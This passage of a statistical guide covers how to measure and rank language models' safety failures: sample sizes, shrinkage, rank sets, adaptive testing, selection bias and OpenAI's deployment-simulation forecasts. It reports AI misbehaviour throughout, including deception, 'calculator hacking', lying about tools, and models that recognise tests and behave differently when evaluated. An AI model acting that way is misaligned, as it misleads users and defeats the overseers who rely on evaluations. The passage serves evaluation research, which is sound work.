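With n expert labels per model, the standard error of the difference between A and B is √((0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97)/n), or √(0.0487/n). A test at the 5% level finds a difference if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap varies around the true one, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, the true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting 0.01 = 2.80 × √(0.0487/n) gives

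n = 2.80² × 0.0487 / 0.01², or about 3,800 labels per model.

The formula divides by the square of the gap, so small gaps require many more labels. Separating 2% from 4% takes about 1,140 labels per model, but separating 2% from 2.5% takes about 13,800.

These numbers apply when the evaluator has to show that the models differ. If she only has to pick one, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad, she can take the model with the lower observed rate. About 350 labels per model give her an 80% chance of picking A and an expected regret of 0.2 points. With her 100 labels, the chance is about 67% (if she settles ties with a coin) and the expected regret is 0.33 points. She would want stronger evidence if B were already in use and switching were costly.

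A test that widens the gap between the models also needs fewer labels. If a harder set of prompts raised the deception rates to 20% and 30%, about 290 labels per model would be enough. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) instead made mathematics and general knowledge questions easier. They gave weak models part of a worked solution, which spread out scores that had been close together. With a hint, one attempt per problem ranked nearly equal models as accurately as five attempts without one. This works only if the changed test keeps the models in the same order, which they found was approximately true for their hints. A harder safety test may change the order. In the opening example, A is safer than B in chats but more deceptive in long agent tasks.

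### Testing both models on the same cases

The 3,800 labels assume separate samples of conversations for A and B. If the evaluator instead runs both models on the same prompts, some of the luck in the choice of prompts affects both and cancels out. The variance of the difference becomes

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)]/n,

where the covariance is positive if the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

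Suppose both models deceive on 1.5% of prompts, A alone on another 0.5% and B alone on another 1.5%. The rates are still 2% and 3%, and the correlation between the models' results is 0.6. Prompts on which both deceive, or neither does, contribute nothing to the difference. The variance of the difference on a single prompt is therefore the share on which exactly one model deceives, 2%, minus the square of the 1-point gap, which gives 0.0199 instead of 0.0487. About 1,560 prompts are now enough for 80% power. In that sample, A alone would deceive about 8 times and B alone about 23 times, and evaluators can use McNemar's test to check whether a split this uneven could be due to chance.

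Pairing saves more prompts when the two models' failures overlap more. If A deceived only on prompts where B also did, about 780 prompts would be enough. If their failures were unrelated, pairing would save almost none. Two checkpoints of one model probably share many failures, while models from different developers may share few. The evaluator can estimate the overlap from a pilot study, but these failures are so rare that a small pilot would contain hardly any.

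### The winner's curse

Suppose 20 models all have a true safety score of 80%, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The highest measured score will on average be about 85.6%, because the largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the centre, and 1.87 × 3 = 5.6. This is called the winner's curse: the luck that puts a model at the top also inflates its score. On average, the top score exceeds the true score by 3.5 points with 5 models and by 7.5 with 100.

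The best model's measured score is especially misleading when failures are rare. If 20 models each deceive users in 2% of conversations and experts label 100 transcripts from each, there is a 94% chance that at least one model's transcripts will contain no deception.

Since these models are equally good, choosing the top one causes no regret, but the evaluator will think it is safer than it is. When models really differ, luck can also lead her to choose the wrong one. Models with few labels are more likely to appear at either end of the ranking, because their scores vary more.

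One remedy is to shrink each score towards the average of all the models:

shrunken score = average + w × (score − average),

where w is the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error. This is partial pooling across models. To estimate the variance of the true scores, the evaluator subtracts the squared standard error from the variance of the measured scores. If the measured scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, this gives 25 − 9 = 16, so w is 16/25, or 0.64. A top score of 90% with an average of 80% then becomes 86.4%. If the measured scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, chance alone could explain the spread, so w is zero and every estimate is 80%.

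Shrinkage can change the ranking if some scores are less precise than others. Suppose one model scores 92% with a standard error of 6 points and another scores 88% with a standard error of 2. If true scores average 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the first score shrinks to 83.7% and the second to 86.4%. The assumption that the models are exchangeable matters here too, because the score of a model that really is unusual will shrink too far.

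Testing the winner on new data does not require that assumption. The evaluator chooses a model using one set of labels, then estimates its rate using only new labels on new cases. The usual confidence interval is then valid because the new labels did not affect the choice. If the result disappoints her and she switches to the runner-up, she has used the second set for selection too, so she needs new labels on another set of new cases to test the runner-up.

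### Comparing many models at once

Twenty models make 190 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 9.5 false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which limits the chance of any false difference to 5%. With 190 tests, an observed gap has to exceed 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96, and distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 3% with 80% power takes about 9,800 labels per model. If the evaluator had named one model in advance and compared only the other 19 with it, she would need about 7,200 labels per model.

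Holm's version of the correction compares the smallest p-value with 5%/190, the next with 5%/189 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection as the original correction and never finds fewer differences.

She can use the corrected tests to give each model a rank set, the range of positions consistent with the data. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. Suppose experts label 1,000 transcripts from each of four models and find deception in 1%, 3%, 4% and 9%. Four models form six pairs, so the corrected threshold is 2.64 standard errors, and only the gap between 3% and 4% falls below it. The first model's rank set is therefore 1, the second and third models' are both 2 to 3, and the last model's is 4. A and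 B, with 100 labels each, both have a rank set of 1 to 2.

### Rankings from pairwise preferences

Many chatbot leaderboards rank models by preference. A person or an automated judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

A model half a unit stronger than its opponent wins 62% of the time, and one a full unit stronger wins 73%. Software finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Two models that were never matched directly can still be compared through shared opponents.

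Giving each model a single strength works only if preferences are consistent. If X is half a unit stronger than Y, and Y half a unit stronger than Z, then X has to beat Z 73% of the time. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 60% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, the fitted strengths are all the same and the predicted chance of winning is 50% for every pair. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) avoids the assumption of consistency by ranking models on their win rate, the probability that people prefer a model's answer to one from another model picked at random. A model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison.

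Neither kind of ranking measures how often a model misbehaves, so even the top model may be unsafe. If models A and B deceive users independently, exactly one of them does so on about 4.9% of prompts. On nearly all the others, neither answer is deceptive, and people choose between them for other reasons, such as style or helpfulness.

Combining several judges can also hide an important disagreement. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a terse, correct piece of code and a polished one with a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers the correct answer 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges prefer it only 15% of the time. Pooling the three judges lowers the expert's 62% to 31%, so the buggy answer ranks first.

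Yu and colleagues' method estimates a consensus ranking, how closely each judge follows it, and the systematic disagreements that remain. In their example, the consensus still ranks the buggy answer first because the two general-purpose judges outweigh the expert, but the method shows the disagreement.

### Prediction-powered ranking

Chatzi and colleagues use prediction-powered inference to estimate each model's win rate from a few human comparisons and many by a language-model judge. They then compute a joint confidence region, the set of plausible combinations of win rates. If no point in the region gives two models the same win rate, one is clearly better than the other. For each model, they count how many others are clearly better and how many are clearly worse, which gives its rank set, the ranks it could plausibly hold.

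Because the region covers all the models at once, the method needs no correction for multiple comparisons. With enough human comparisons, the rank sets together contain the true ranking at least as often as the evaluator specifies, for example 95% of the time. In experiments with human votes from Chatbot Arena and three judges (GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and GPT-4), these rank sets were more likely to contain the human ranking than rank sets based on a judge alone, which were often inconsistent with it.

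The guarantee is approximate when there are few human comparisons. The problem should be milder than in the example of two deceptions in 100 labels, because preferences between similar models are close to evenly split, and the bell-curve approximation works better for even splits. Applying the method to deception rates would make the problem worse again.

Intervals and rank sets also assume that the votes are a fair sample. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes with the most influence on a Bradley–Terry ranking. They found that removing these votes, a very small fraction of the total, could change which model came first.

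A statistically significant lead can still depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose users compare two models in a million votes, and one wins 501,500 to 498,500. The lead is 3 standard errors from an even split, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But removing 3,001 of the leader's wins, 0.3% of all votes, would put the other model first. The significance test is still valid, because random sampling would hardly ever remove only the leader's wins. But this sensitivity matters if a few votes might come from bots, careless users or people with an interest in the result.

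### Spending labels on the models still in contention

Suppose three more models, with deception rates of 6%, 10% and 15%, join A and B. Labelling all five equally would waste money on models that are clearly not the best. Methods for best-arm identification, named after the arms of slot machines, use early results to decide where to spend the remaining labels. One version works as follows:

1. Experts label the same number of new transcripts from every remaining model.
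2. The evaluator finds the model with the lowest observed rate so far.
3. She drops every model whose rate exceeds the leader's by more than a set margin of error.
4. She repeats these steps until one model remains or the labels run out.

With a margin of 3 standard errors, and if the observed rates matched the true ones, the worst model would drop out after roughly 80 labels, the next after 150 and the third after 430. Separating A from B would take about 4,400 labels for each model. The total would be about 9,400 labels, compared with 21,900 if all five models had received 4,400. Most of the 9,400 would go to comparing A and B, and this procedure does not reduce the number of labels needed for that comparison.

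She can save many more labels if she is willing to choose a model up to 1.5 points worse than the best, because she can then stop once the data rule out a larger regret. On the same assumptions, that takes about 700 labels each for A and B, and 2,100 for all five models.

When the number of labels is fixed, she can use successive halving, which drops the worse half of the models after each round. With eight models and 2,400 labels, each of the three rounds would use 800 labels. Every model would get 100 labels in the first round, the best four another 200 each in the second, and the last two another 400 each in the third. The two finalists would then have 700 labels each, instead of the 300 that an equal split would give. If they were A and B, this would raise the chance of picking A from about 78% to about 88%.

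The margin in the first procedure has to allow for repeated checks. If she compared two equally good models ten times as labels accumulated, and stopped whenever the gap exceeded 1.96 standard errors, she would wrongly find a difference about 19% of the time instead of 5%. A wider margin corrects this but doesn't remove the bias in the final estimates, so the surviving model still needs a fresh test. The bias arises because a model with an unlucky first batch drops out and gets no more labels that could bring its estimated rate back down.

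### Small subsets of test cases

An evaluator can also save money by running every model on fewer cases. In 2024, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues reported in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 carefully chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, which has about 14,000. One way to choose such questions is to use item response theory, a method from educational testing.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They assume that

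P(model m passes item j) = 1/(1 + e^−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates better models from worse ones. "Ability" here means a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request.

An item's information about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. An item with a discrimination of 2 gives information of 1 for a model with a 50% chance of passing it. For a model two units more able, the chance of passing is 98% and the information is 0.07, so it would take about 14 such items to give the same information. An adaptive test therefore picks the most informative item for the current estimate of the model's ability, updates the estimate after the response, and repeats.

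On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and the resulting rankings correlated with the full ones at 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage fell to between 4% and 21% at 25 items, and with 50 items random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing kept its advantage for longer on a combined score across all eight, where random choice needed about 55 items to match adaptive testing with 25. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that adaptive testing cut the number of items about a hundredfold on benchmarks whose items vary widely in discrimination, and by less on the others.

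Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that the benchmarks measure different kinds of safety. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that merely look harmful. A model could therefore rise in some safety rankings by refusing more of everything. An evaluator who wants one ranking has to decide how much weight to give each behaviour.

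Item response theory can also reveal unusual patterns of answers, such as passing hard items while failing easy ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be especially cautious on some items because they were being evaluated. A test that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models caught 90% to 97% of these cases. The test caught only 35% of cases when models were cautious on every item, because those models looked like ordinary models with higher ability. Comparing the models' ability with earlier results caught 84% of those cases. A model trained to hide such behaviour would probably be harder to catch.

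### What a small subset can rank

A subset's ranking can correlate highly with the full benchmark's ranking and still put close models in the wrong order. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured the smallest gap on the full benchmark at which a subset orders two models correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions, no method could reliably order models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On MMLU, the smallest gap was 20 points for a random subset of 10 questions and 12.5 points for *tinyBenchmarks*.

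With about 250 questions, random subsets were competitive with the other methods, and the smallest gap at which models could be ordered reliably was 2 points or less, which is still up to twice the gap between A and B. When Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models of similar size, 51% of the pairs were within 5 points, too close for any method to order reliably with 25 questions. The best model in a group is often easier to identify, because it is further ahead of most of the others.

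Random subsets do well partly because all the models face the same questions. An easy subset raises every score, so it can still rank the models correctly even though the scores are too high. But *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) points out that results can vary a lot from one random subset to another. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, estimating that score from a random 100 of them gives a standard error of 3.8 points.

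The same approach can select whole datasets. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, used 5 of 112 datasets to reproduce a ranking of time-series classifiers with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. For recommender systems, their methods did little better than random selection. Even a correlation of 0.95 can lead to choosing the wrong model. A ranking of 20 models that swapped the first and fifth but was otherwise correct would have a Spearman correlation of 0.98.

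### Known models and new ones

Most of these methods learn from the scores of models already run on the full benchmark. Predicting the score of a new model that is better than all of them is much harder than predicting the score of another model from the same group, because it requires extrapolation rather than interpolation.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods of predicting a model's full benchmark score from its results on at most 50 items. The tests covered 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each. When the new models came from the same group as the models with known results, a very simple method did well. It picked 50 items at random and predicted the full score with a regression fitted to the known models' results. This reduced the average error by 37% compared with simply averaging the new model's results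 on the 50 items. The best method from *tinyBenchmarks*, which selects its items, reduced it by 30%. Learning how the subset relates to the full score therefore mattered more than choosing the items carefully.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted the methods to weaker models and predicted the scores of the strongest ones. None of the earlier methods consistently beat the plain average. A regression can only capture patterns among the models it was fitted to. If the fitted models that pass nearly all of the 50 items average 88% on the full benchmark, the regression will predict about 88% for a new model with the same results on those items, even if its true score is 97%.

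One method, augmented inverse propensity weighting, did beat the plain average in both situations. It works like prediction-powered inference, but instead of the judge's labels it uses predictions of the new model's result on each item, based on the known models' results. Even if the predictions are poor, the estimate approaches the true score as the sample grows. The gains were modest and shrank as the new models outperformed the known ones by more.

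Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly split their models at random, fitted the item parameters on three quarters and tested the method on the rest, so their results are for models from the same pool as those used for fitting. In a summary for general readers, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they warn that future models will need their own calibration. Their short tests are a reasonable way to monitor successive versions of a familiar model, but a decision to release a much stronger model needs a larger random sample.

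A new model may also fail items that earlier models passed. Before fitting, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of 5,255 items, including every item on which all the models had the same result. Those items can't help rank the models, and an adaptive test would also rarely choose items that nearly all of them pass. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model is safe should still keep some items that all or nearly all earlier models passed.

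## Test cases that do not represent deployment

Most of the methods so far assume that the evaluator's cases are a random sample from deployment, or that she knows each one's chance of selection. Often neither is true. A developer may keep conversations only from users who agree to share them, and an outside evaluator may have only prompts written as tests. If misbehaviour is more common in the conversations she sees than in the rest, her estimate will be too high, and collecting more conversations from the same source will not correct it. Statisticians call this error selection bias.

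### A million transcripts worth 400

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average. For a misbehaviour rate, it is

observed rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where f is the share of all conversations that are in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome over all conversations, which is √(θ(1 − θ)) for a true rate θ. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between being in the sample and containing misbehaviour. The formula holds however the sample came about, provided the labels are correct.

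Suppose users have 100 million conversations with A, and the evaluator has a million of them, all correctly labelled. Then f is 1%, √((1 − f)/f) is 9.95, and σ is 0.14 for a true rate of 2%. If ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.14, or 0.7 percentage points, so she observes 2.7%. A random sample of about 400 conversations would have a standard error of the same size. Her million transcripts therefore estimate the rate about as accurately as 400 random ones, but the usual 95% interval runs from 2.66% to 2.73%, which excludes the true rate.

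A correlation of 0.005 is about 50 times the typical ρ in a random sample from this population (about 0.0001). It means that a conversation with misbehaviour is 36% more likely to be in the sample than one without, which could easily happen if the users who share their data use the model for different tasks from other users. If a sample of 10,000 transcripts favoured misbehaviour to the same degree, it would also give a misbehaviour rate of 2.7% on average and would be as informative as about 380 random transcripts. The other 990,000 transcripts add the equivalent of about 20 more.

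With the same ρ and f, ten million transcripts from a billion conversations would also give an estimate only as accurate as one from a simple random sample of 400. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies Meng's formula to machine-learning data and likewise concludes that more data cannot make up for biased sampling.

Surveys of people provide real examples of unrepresentative samples, because an official count sometimes reveals the true answer. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021, the survey overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points. In April, a week's responses were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited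 from a random sample of postal addresses, produced 95% intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's error also grew over the months, so its trend was wrong as well as its level.

Meng points out that an evaluator cannot estimate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample contains no information about the cases outside it. The evaluator has to learn about those cases from another source, such as a small random sample or the errors of earlier evaluations.

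### Reweighting test cases

An evaluator who knows how her test cases differ from deployment can correct for the difference. In the opening example, A deceives users in 0.5% of chats and 8% of long agent tasks. Chats make up 80% of deployment but only half of the test set. She gives each case a weight equal to its group's share of deployment divided by its share of the test set, which is 1.6 for chats and 0.4 for agent tasks. A's rate falls from 4.25% to

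0.5 × 1.6 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 8% = 2%.

B's rate is 3% in both groups, so it stays at 3%, and A is again the safer model.

Uneven weights can reduce precision. For B, 1,000 test cases weighted in this way give an estimate about as precise as 735 random ones would. If only 50 of the 1,000 were chats, each chat would have a weight of 16, and the whole set would be about as precise as 78 random cases.

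Reweighting also corrects only for differences that the evaluator has measured. Suppose A deceives users in 2% of agent tasks when its tools work and in 20% when one fails, and tools fail in a third of deployed tasks. If no tools fail in the test, she will measure 2% on agent tasks instead of 8%, and her reweighted total will be 0.8%. Even the wording of the prompts within a group can change the rate. In the vaccination study, the US Census Bureau's survey weighted its respondents by education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political partisanship, which the survey did not weight for, may be part of the reason.

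### When part of deployment is never tested

Reweighting needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case in deployment also occurs in the test set. If the test set has no cases like a share u of those in deployment, and the model misbehaves at rate r in the rest, its overall rate of misbehavior in deployment could be anywhere from (1 − u)r to (1 − u)r + u.

If the test set contained only chats, the evaluator would know only that A's overall rate is between 0.4% and 20.4%, even if she measured its rate on chats exactly. B's would be between 2.4% and 22.4%, so she could not rank them. An assumption can narrow the range. If she is confident that A deceives users in at most 10% of agent tasks, she can be equally confident that its overall rate is at most 2.4%.

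Even small gaps matter when the limit is low. If A's rate is 2% in the tested part, and she has to show without further assumptions that its overall rate is below 5%, the untested part can make up at most about 3% of deployment.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a model in use can test the next one on conversations that people really had. OpenAI published a method for this, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

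1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after removing identifying information.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message, which gives a prefix, and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Grade the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search them for new kinds.
5. After release, grade real responses in the same way and compare the rates.

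Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of four models, the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each forecast needs prefixes from an earlier model, so they could make three forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered revised predictions on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

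The sample leaves out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attachments and users who do not share their data, so the forecasts cover only part of what OpenAI's models do. The same automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, produced both the predicted and the observed rates. A close match between them therefore shows that the simulation resembles deployment, but it cannot reveal the grader's errors.

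### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were much larger. One involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the observed rate was 35.2.

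Misbehaviour rates often change little between releases, so a median error of a factor of 1.5 is less impressive than it sounds. Based on calculations from the published figures, reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 also gives a median error of about a factor of 1.5, and its largest error is about a factor of 5 instead of 21.

| Comparison | Result for the simulation | Result for the alternative |
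|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, against difficult prompts (three releases, changes of 1.5× or more) | 12 of 13 right (92%) | 7 of 13 right (54%) |
| GPT-5.4 rates, against difficult prompts | closer in 6 of 9 categories | closer in 3 |
| GPT-5.4 rates, against GPT-5.2's rates | closer in 11 of 20 | closer in 9 |
| The same, where the rate changed by 1.5× or more | closer in 8 of 11 | closer in 3 |

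OpenAI's ordinary safety tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In five of the 13 cases, only the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change, while the difficult prompts alone did so in none (McNemar's test, p = 0.06). Three of those five cases concern extremist content, where the difficult prompts produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change.

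Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would make more accurate predictions than the previous model's rates, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better when behaviour changed. For example, it predicted that the rate of lying about tools would rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 207. It was more accurate in 8 of 11 such comparisons, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good 11% of the time. A developer also does not know before release which rates will change.

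Most of the largest errors remained when GPT-5.4 was replayed on prefixes from its own deployment, so their main cause was the difference between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error from using GPT-5.2's prefixes would have been a factor of about 2.5.

### When a model recognises the test

Reweighting and replaying both assume that a model is as likely to misbehave on a case in a test as on the same case in deployment. This assumption fails if the model recognises that it is in a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and then behaves differently. If A recognised 99% of test cases as tests and never deceived anyone in those, the evaluator would find about 2 deceptions among 10,000 perfectly representative cases instead of 200. A larger test would not reveal the problem. A model that recognises tests more often could also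 look safer than one that is equally deceptive in deployment.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness that it was being tested. A separate copy of the model judged whether each transcript came from a test. Automated monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

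| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for exploiting the grading | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

The simulated conversations were far closer to real use than any of the traditional tests. The copy of GPT-5.2 mostly identified tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

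These measures have gaps. A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and the monitors would miss awareness that the model doesn't express in its written reasoning. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations. In a real forecast, an older model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might notice that they weren't its own. The average could also hide higher awareness in the few conversations where serious misbehaviour is possible.

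### What old conversations leave out

Replaying ordinary conversations reveals little about very rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic was about 0.003%. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 examples on average and almost certainly at least 10, which Williams and colleagues assumed would be enough for their audit to detect the behaviour. The audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million, unless the developer samples risky cases more often and corrects for the oversampling.

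Agent sessions are hard to replay because they depend on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. Giving an untested model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A GPT-5.4-based judge, shown a real and a simulated session, at first mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour but do not compare the forecasts with its behaviour after release.

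Old conversations also show only what people asked of the old model. A more capable model may attract new users and new tasks, and reweighting the old conversations cannot add cases they lack, including triggers that never occurred in them. If 5% of conversations after release were of a new kind, and a forecast of 2% held for the rest, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 6.9%.

### Public conversations as a substitute

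Outside evaluators usually cannot see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

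Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. For each kind of misbehaviour, they ranked the models by rate on WildChat and by rate in deployment. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which is useful but too low to choose between models with similar rates. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agent tasks. WildChat has few such tasks, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

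Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from four developers. For 11 models, their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. They suggest that ordinary conversations may contain information about serious misbehaviour, or that both rankings may mainly reflect common faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. An evaluator concerned about serious misbehaviour should not rely on the agreement until someone has established which explanation is right.

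### Choosing a model when conditions change

A change in conditions can make every model worse without affecting which one is best. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (September 2026), Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues tested when this holds. They repeatedly trained 48 small neural networks on biological data, ranked them on validation data similar to the training data, and compared that ranking with the networks' errors under deployment conditions.

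On tasks about the properties of molecules, the networks' validation and deployment rankings had correlations of 0.44 to 0.77, even when deployment involved unfamiliar molecular structures. On two protein tasks and one about drug response, the correlations were 0.01, −0.10 and 0.19. In one of the protein tasks, the networks learned from variants that worked relatively poorly and then predicted the performance of better ones. The network with the best validation score had a median error of 22.92, compared with 23.05 for a random choice and 20.58 for the best network. The best networks were typically wider and used a higher learning rate than those with the best validation scores, so more validation data of the same kind would not have helped.

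Choosing networks by internal properties that are supposed to predict performance on new data did not reliably help. On the other protein task, this method favoured networks that gave nearly the same prediction for every protein. Those networks had a low average error but could not tell good variants from bad ones.

The correlations were measured on small networks, so they don't show how well safety tests rank language models. The distinction still applies to A and B. A is safer if agent tasks make up less than a third of deployment, and B is safer above that. Agent tasks are currently a fifth of deployment, so the evaluator should choose A for today's users, but she would need to reconsider if a new product brought in many more agent tasks.

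## What zero observed failures can show

A sample of 100 of A's transcripts may contain no deception by chance, even though A's true rate is 2%. For rarer and more serious behaviour, such as sabotage, the count is usually zero. A count of zero limits how high the rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

A model that fails with probability p on each trial gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%. At any higher rate, at least one failure would have appeared more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

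p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying bound to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n | Failures per million uses at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
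| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | about 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even 3,000 clean trials are compatible with 1,000 failures in a million uses. The evaluator needs about 3 million clean trials to support a limit of one failure in a million. At the $500 per transcript assumed earlier, expert labels for all 3 million would cost $1.5 billion.

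Kaur examines how far a test with no failures should shift an evaluator's opinion between two possible failure rates, one half the other. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the odds of a 1% failure rate versus 0.5% fall by a factor of 14, but the odds of 0.1% versus 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. For the higher pair of rates, even one failure would be reassuring, because a 1% rate predicts about five. Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with the sample sizes that such calculations require, and found the suites large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

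### When the bound fails

The bound assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble deployment, and that the evaluator recognises every failure.

If the 3,000 clean trials are 100 prompts with 30 runs each, and repeated runs of a prompt always give the same result, the bound is 2.95% instead of 0.1%. Failures can also come in bursts, for example when one mistake in a long session leads to others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by adding a second unknown, the probability that the trial after a failure also fails. If that probability is 90% and the overall failure rate is 1%, failures arrive in bursts of ten on average, with long clean stretches between them. The chance that 300 trials in a row are clean is then 73%, compared with 5% if trials are independent.

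The trials also have to resemble deployment. If only 30 of the 3,000 were long agent tasks, the results would only bound the failure rate on such tasks at 9.5%. If agent tasks made up a fifth of deployment, the overall failure rate could then be 1.9%, which is 19 times the apparent bound of 0.1%. Even when the mix of tasks matches deployment, the trials can be unrepresentative if the model detects that it is being evaluated and behaves differently.

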